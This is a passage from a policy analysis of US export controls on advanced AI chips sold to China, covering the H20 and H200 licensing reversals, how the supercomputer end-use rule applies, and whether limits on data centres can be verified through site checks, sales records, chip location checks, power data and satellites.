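IFP had expected those competitors to struggle. It wrote that Huawei might have stockpiled enough parts for only about a million units of its best chip, which had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance. By August 2026, Chinese-made chips dominated the domestic market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). That favours Huang's prediction, but the Chinese government was also steering companies away from Nvidia, so it is hard to tell how much the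 American restriction contributed. Huang's argument was about whether the restriction was wise, so it could be right even if every H20 went into a supercomputer.

### The reversal of July 2025

Three months after stopping H20 sales, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume them (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia still had to apply for licences, but the government now intended to grant them.

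The decision to license the H20 was a sharp change from the usual presumption of denial. BIS did not publicly say it was relying on the exception for goods with an uncontrolled foreign equivalent. The chip hadn't changed since April, and a hall of 5,000 H20s was as much a supercomputer as before. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets.

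In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed H20 and MI308 sales in China. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. The payments also did nothing to reduce the risk described in the April notice, because they didn't make the chips any less useful in a supercomputer.

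BIS has not published any limits on cluster size for individual H20 licences. If there are none, the July decision suggests that the government was willing to accept the supercomputer risk for the sake of trade, or that it had cited the risk in April mainly as a legal means of stopping the chip. The choice of bandwidth as the measure makes the second explanation more convincing.

### Can a licensed H200 go into a Chinese supercomputer?

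President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a much faster chip. BIS put the policy into effect the next month (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The government now took its share as a 25 percent tariff, which it could collect because the chips had to enter the United States before going to China.

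The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS had used memory bandwidth against the H20 in an unpublished notice, and this rule brought it into the published rules as a condition for more lenient treatment. Among other conditions, an American laboratory must test the chips, and total exports of a product to China cannot exceed half of what its American customers have received.

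An H200 has the same arithmetic speeds as an H100, about 34 teraflops in FP64 and 67 in FP32. It is therefore around 34 times as fast as an H20 in the format used for weapons simulation. About 3,000 H200s are enough to reach either limit in the supercomputer definition, and at IFP's spacing they fit in the envelope even if BIS measures to a 13-foot ceiling. The licences reported in 2026 were for far more:

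| H200s for one company | FP64 petaflops (limit 100) | FP32 petaflops (limit 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, roughly what several companies had received by November | 340 | 670 |
| 75,000, the maximum reported in May | 2,550 | 5,025 |
| 100,000, the maximum reported in August | 3,400 | 6,700 |

The official texts don't directly address whether a buyer may put these chips in one machine. The supercomputer control adds no licence requirement for the chip, because its list leaves out 3A090. The position of servers can be less clear, because the list includes 5A992 and BIS puts some AI servers in a subdivision of that entry. Read literally, the control covers those servers if the seller knows they are for a supercomputer.

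If it does, the exporter must determine which review policy applies. BIS amended section 744.23 to allow case-by-case review, but only for items in the section's paragraph on advanced chips for Chinese companies abroad. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) interprets the change more generously, saying that eligible exports keep case-by-case review even if they are also subject to section 744.23. The January rule lends support to this reading because it provides that the new policy prevails if an application meets the criteria of more than one review policy.

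The exporter must also certify that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence uses, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The certification also excludes parties on the Entity List, which rules out NUDT and most of the national supercomputing centres, but it doesn't mention supercomputers. In the introduction to the rule, BIS describes the certification more broadly, as covering transactions prohibited by "end user/use controls", and an exporter might take that to include section 744.23. But the detailed certification is the part with legal force, and a prohibition on exporting without a licence doesn't stop BIS from granting one.

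A company such as Tencent can apparently put licensed H200s in a machine that meets the definition of a supercomputer, unless BIS has added a condition to the licence. BIS asks applicants about the buyer's physical security and remote users, but not how many chips will share a network or how much space they will fill, which it would need to know to apply the definition.

An application to send the ordinary parts around the chips, such as server processors, to the same hall would normally still face a presumption of denial. BIS has not explained how the two policies fit together. A supplier could reasonably argue that it makes no sense for BIS to refuse the processors after approving the much more powerful chips.

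### Where things stood in late 2026

American approval led to few deliveries at first. In May the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies had held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which reportedly feared that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

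The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. James reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Chips kept in Hong Kong could still fall under the supercomputer control, because the United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export control. Financial Express reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November, pending permission to enter the mainland.

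Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them. Nvidia did not explain why or say whether it would resume. Harvey Jones, its newly appointed chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The supercomputer control did not cause the halt, because the January policy still allowed the sales.

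## Can a limit on a whole facility be checked from abroad?

An outsider can check parts of the limit. Sales records show roughly how many chips a Chinese company has received, and satellite images show where it has built large data centres. But finding out whether the chips form one machine that fits in 41,600 cubic feet usually takes a visit or the operator's help. The United States has used visits to police computer exports before, but it has never managed to make many in China.

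### Who can see what?

To decide whether a hall is a supercomputer under the rule, an enforcer must know which chips it contains, how many there are, whether they share a fast network and how much space they take up. To prove a violation, the enforcer also needs dates, because the supplier must have known about the machine when it shipped the goods.

| Fact | Who knows it at the time of sale | Who can find it out a year later |
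|---|---|---|
| Which chips | Chip maker, server builder, reseller | Operator, visiting inspector |
| How many | Each seller, for its own orders | Operator, or an inspector who can enter every room |
| How connected | Operator's designers, and partly the network supplier | Operator, or an inspector who can examine the network |
| In what space | Operator's designers | Operator, visiting inspector |
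| When | Each seller, for its own shipping dates | Operator, for the date it connected the chips |

A network supplier can roughly estimate how many servers a customer wants to connect from the number of switch ports it orders, which chip invoices don't show. Nvidia sells both AI chips and InfiniBand equipment, so it can sometimes combine information from both kinds of order.

The exporter has the legal duty but can observe very little after delivery. By then the customer owns the servers and can move them, resell them or connect them to others. Unless the contract says otherwise, the exporter has no right to enter the building. It may learn something from a warranty claim or a request for technical help, but the customer decides what to mention. The operator knows everything in the table, but BIS has little power over a Chinese operator except the threat of cutting off its supplies.

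Timing is another problem, because the machine may be only a plan when the goods ship. An inspector who measures the finished hall a year later learns how big it is, but not what the salesperson knew. Showing what the salesperson knew takes emails or witnesses, as in the Cadence case.

### The compulsory visits of 1998

In 1997 American companies shipped several high-performance computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China. Congress responded with a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. It required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer rated at 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS, the speed measure of the time, to a civilian buyer in any of 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. Commerce also had to verify every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery, whether or not it had needed a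 licence.

When GAO reviewed the programme in 1999, inspectors had to record the computer's serial number and location under Commerce's guidelines and, if possible, find out whether anyone had upgraded it. They also had to ask who could use it remotely and note whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. Most of these questions would still be useful in an AI data centre, although Commerce wrote them for a single machine.

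Exporters reported 390 such computers in the first year, and Commerce completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 percent. Of the 286 it had not checked, 187 were exports to China. China had allowed no checks before June 1998, when Commerce reached an arrangement with the country's trade ministry. Commerce considered it futile to ask to see computers that had arrived before the arrangement or that lacked the required end-user certificates. Its inspection teams went to Russia, Israel, Egypt and India in fiscal 1998, but not to China.

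All 104 completed checks were favourable, which meant that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. Another check, still unfinished, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Visits could therefore catch a computer that had gone to the wrong place, but they were much worse at showing what a computer was used for. In testimony to the Senate in 2000, GAO said the visits helped to detect and deter diversion but "do not verify computer end use". A computer that is modelling an aircraft wing during a visit can be used for something else the following week.

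The supercomputer control is easier to check in this respect, because an inspector only needs to establish the machine's size, not what it calculates.

GAO found that some exporters also avoided the 1998 system by cancelling their licence applications and selling the customer computers below 2,000 MTOPS instead. A buyer could connect several of these computers. By January 2006, McLoughlin and Fergusson expected that members of Congress might try to repeal some of the act's computer controls.

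### Can BIS visit Chinese data centres?

BIS still makes these visits, which it calls end-use checks. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* describes one as an on-site verification of whether a foreign company is a reliable recipient of controlled goods and is following the rules. BIS can make a check before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. It can also check goods that shipped without a licence, so American law allowed it to ask to see a hall of H20s in 2024.

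The Chinese government could block these checks, though. Until October 2022, it "had not allowed us to conduct a check in over two years", a BIS official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). BIS then announced that if it could not complete a check within 60 days, it could put the company on its Unverified List, and after another 60 days could move it to the Entity List. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in about a year. In September 2024, its head of enforcement, Matthew Axelrod, was still praising China's improved cooperation, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024).

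The most recent detailed figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). They cover checks after shipment, in Hong Kong as well as the mainland:

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks after shipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.57 million | 84 |
| 2021 | 2.07 million | 84 |
| 2022 | 2.02 million | 62 |
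| 2023 | 1.91 million | 238 |
| 2024 | 1.79 million | 174 |

The checks listed for 2021 and 2022 are hard to reconcile with the official's remark that two years passed without any. The most likely explanation is that most of them were in Hong Kong. Some of the checks in the table also never took place.

Over the five years, BIS selected about one export in 14,600 for a check, but that ratio isn't very informative because most exports are harmless and BIS tries to choose risky ones. To stay below the FP32 limit, the H20s on order in April 2025 would have had to be spread across at least 294 halls. Visiting each hall once would have taken more checks than BIS selected in China and Hong Kong in any of those years, and one visit would not show what the operator connected afterwards.

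BIS has few people for this work. It made more than 1,100 checks in over 50 countries in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). When it received extra money because of the war in Ukraine, it hired 16 special agents, six intelligence analysts and two more export control officers, who make visits abroad. It posted one officer to Finland and the other to Taiwan.

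BIS has also lost track of some checks. The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks in the table had stayed open for months or years, and that BIS had never carried out 23 of them. In 13 cases, staff had not put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on an internal watch list. BIS managers learned about the overdue checks from the audit and accepted both of its recommendations.

The way BIS chooses its checks is especially poorly suited to a limit on whole clusters. Its specialists search millions of shipping records largely by hand and keep track with spreadsheets, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026). One specialist looked back 12 months for suspicious shipments and another up to five years. To spot a supercomputer in these records, a specialist would have to add up purchases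 from several sellers for the same address, and one who looked back only a year could miss earlier purchases.

If BIS did get into a hall with 4,546 H20s, an inspector could identify the servers, count about 143 racks and measure the room in an afternoon. The network would be harder to judge. BIS tells the foreign government or the company before it visits, and although the racks would be hard to hide, an engineer could unplug the cables between two halls in minutes. The inspector would need to see the switches, and probably the software that assigns jobs to servers, to know whether the halls normally work together.

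### Getting data centres to report on themselves

BIS has more leverage when a company wants something from it. Its Validated End-User programme lets foreign companies that it has screened in advance receive certain goods without a licence for each shipment. In return, they agree to reviews of their records and to on-site reviews if American officials ask for them. But on-site reviews in China also needed the Chinese government's consent. When GAO examined the programme's early years there, it found that Commerce had not reached an agreement with the government on conducting them, eWeek reported.

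The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024) opened the Validated End User programme to data centres, which could get advanced chips through a faster process if they met security conditions. BIS meant to build what it called "trusted ecosystems" abroad, so the rule was a way to supervise data centres in friendlier countries, not Chinese ones. Applicants had a reason to describe their sites accurately and let inspectors in, because they could otherwise lose access to chips.

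The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 went further. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that training the most advanced models takes large clusters, so it could influence who trained them by controlling where companies built those clusters. The rule would have required licences worldwide, with applications judged by the destination, the amount of computing power and the buyer's security commitments. It would also have capped the computing power going to most countries and limited how much of its own an authorised company could put in any one country.

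A limit on the total chips exported to a country is far easier to check than a limit on a single hall. BIS could add up the exports it had approved without knowing how buyers had wired the chips together. However, smuggled chips would not appear in that total, and a country could use its whole allowance for one giant cluster. The limit on H200 sales to China, set at half of US sales, works the same way, because Nvidia can check it against its own sales records. The H200 conditions in the Federal Register (2026) also require Chinese recipients to screen remote users, which BIS can't check from sales figures.

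American chip companies disliked the diffusion rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025) called it "poorly calibrated" and complained that BIS had written it without formally consulting the industry. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS never enforced the rule, and removed the data-centre authorisation when it rescinded the rule in November 2026.

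*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) introduced a limit of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) on computing for Chinese companies. This limit is much more practical to check than the 2022 limit on petaflops within a given volume, because an operator that rents out computing already has to know how much each customer uses to bill them, and nobody has to measure the space the computers occupy.

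BIS also changed who must check how a data centre is used. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers must warn recipients about this requirement and obtain information on how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them.

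According to Holland & Knight, BIS will presume that a supplier has knowledge of a restricted use if the data centre can't or won't provide that information. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the missing information more mildly, as a red flag that the supplier has to resolve before going ahead. The supercomputer control has no such rule. BIS could apply the newer approach to Chinese buyers of large numbers of servers by presuming that a buyer who refuses to describe its network is building a supercomputer.

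The new rule still depends on companies telling one another the truth. It covers computing that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary, so a supplier may have to find out who its customers' customers are. Existing contracts may not give it the right to ask, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The limit also applies to linked data centres taken together, and the links between them are as hard for an outsider to see as the wiring inside a Chinese hall. BIS asked companies to report themselves if they had already broken its older restrictions on chips for Chinese companies, which suggests that it expected to discover few violations on its own.

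Host governments can help check such a limit. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That would give Malaysian officials a chip count to compare with American export records, but China has no reason to collect such figures for BIS.

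### What an investor can ask for

The Treasury Department reused the supercomputer definition in its rules on American investment in China. The proposed rules covered investments in companies that build or sell machines of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't tightens China restrictions on supercomputer component sales*. The final rule took effect in January 2025.

Investors can check whether a facility meets the definition more easily than exporters can. A start-up seeking money has to explain how it will spend it, and an investor can refuse to pay until it has seen the equipment list, the floor plan and the power contract. Those documents contain nearly all the information needed to apply the definition. An investor with a board seat can keep asking for information after the machine is running. A distributor selling 200 servers can ask for the same documents, but the customer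 can refuse and buy from someone else.

But the rule helps only when a Chinese company wants American investment. Alibaba can pay for a data centre itself, and a state laboratory has no investors. A fund with a small stake may also see little more than a slide presentation.

The Semiconductor Industry Association and the National Venture Capital Association opposed the proposal and estimated that complying could cost as much as $100 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that computing thresholds would soon be out of date and that the government should instead restrict investment by type of company. The thresholds did become outdated, as the firm predicted, but a test by type of company would again make it necessary to separate military from civilian buyers, which is difficult.

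### Can a chip report where it is?

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server at a known place. The chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. The signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so the check can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away.

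IFP recommended this method of checking a chip's location in April 2025. It said the checks could show which country a chip was in without revealing much else about it, were hard to fool, and would need no extra hardware on advanced AI chips. BIS had already made location checks a condition of one authorisation in the diffusion rule, but that requirement ended when the rule did.

Location checks would help against smuggling, but they would add almost nothing to the supercomputer control. Nvidia sold its H20s to China legally, so the country they were in was already known. The checks are also too coarse to show whether chips share a room. One extra millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to about 100 kilometres, while the floor in BIS's example is 24 metres across.

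More detailed reporting is possible in principle. The chips in a training cluster exchange data constantly, so software on the servers could record which ones work together. These records would reveal much more about the operator's business than knowing its country would, and Chinese buyers were already wary of hidden vulnerabilities in the H200. An operator could also keep the cluster off the internet. BIS would then have to decide whether a chip that sent no reports was broken, in storage or in a cluster that its owner wanted to hide.

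### Power meters and satellites

Anyone who knew that a hall contained only AI chips could estimate from its power supply whether it was over the FP32 limit, because chips' power use has risen about as fast as their FP32 speed. Based on the power figures given earlier for High-Flyer's servers, Alibaba's Zhangbei site and Nvidia's planned data centres, reaching the limit of 200 petaflops takes about 3.2 megawatts with A100s, 3.6 with H20s and 4 with Rubin chips. The A100 figure leaves out cooling.

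It is hard to know what the hall contains. Plenty of ordinary data centres use 4 megawatts to store files and run websites. Power use also falls when chips are idle, but the definition counts what they could do. An observer also can't tell from the power figures how many separate networks share the supply.

Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and when each appeared. This is enough to find the largest sites but not to count their chips precisely. Epoch AI's two estimates for Zhangbei, for example, differ by a factor of about two. An error of that size hardly matters for a site with nearly 50 times the FP32 limit. But an image of the roof can't show how Alibaba has divided the chips among networks, or how tightly it has packed the racks. A controlled machine of 22 Rubin racks could also fit in one room of an existing building, with some extra cooling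 equipment outside as the only visible sign.

| | Which chips | How many | How connected | In what space | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only on the day |
| Sales records | Yes | Yes, before any resale | Hints from network orders | No | Shipping dates |
| Location check | Yes | Only those that reply | No | No | Yes, for each reply |
| Power use | No | Rough estimate | No | No | Yes |
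| Satellite images | No | Rough estimate | No | Outside of the building only | Construction dates |

The connections between chips are the hardest fact to establish from outside, but an employee who helped install the network knows exactly what they are. In 2026 the Senate passed a bill to pay for such information and sent it to the House. Whistleblowers would get 10 to 30 percent of the fines that resulted from their reports, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The sponsors were targeting smuggling, but the reward would cover illegal chip exports generally. An engineer in China would take a serious risk by claiming it, so the more likely informant is a salesperson at an American supplier who knows what the customer said it was building.

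### Where the location bill stands

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make companies verify where exported AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version did not require location tracking or remote shutdown, in order to limit the burden on companies. The Commerce Department could choose among several "chip security mechanisms", including location signals, company declarations and periodic audits at the buyer's site.

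The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in an interview in MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. On 30 November 2026, however, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, meaning companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track where chips are for American government audits, Eastland reported.

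Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. This is a serious problem for smuggled chips, which can be moved in a van, but less so for a hall of several thousand chips, although the operator could still change the cabling. Rehman also thought the bill gave Commerce too long to require the mechanisms, up to a year after it became law.

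On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass. An audit under the bill would have to establish whether anyone had illegally diverted the chips to a country such as China, but not how many of them the operator had connected.
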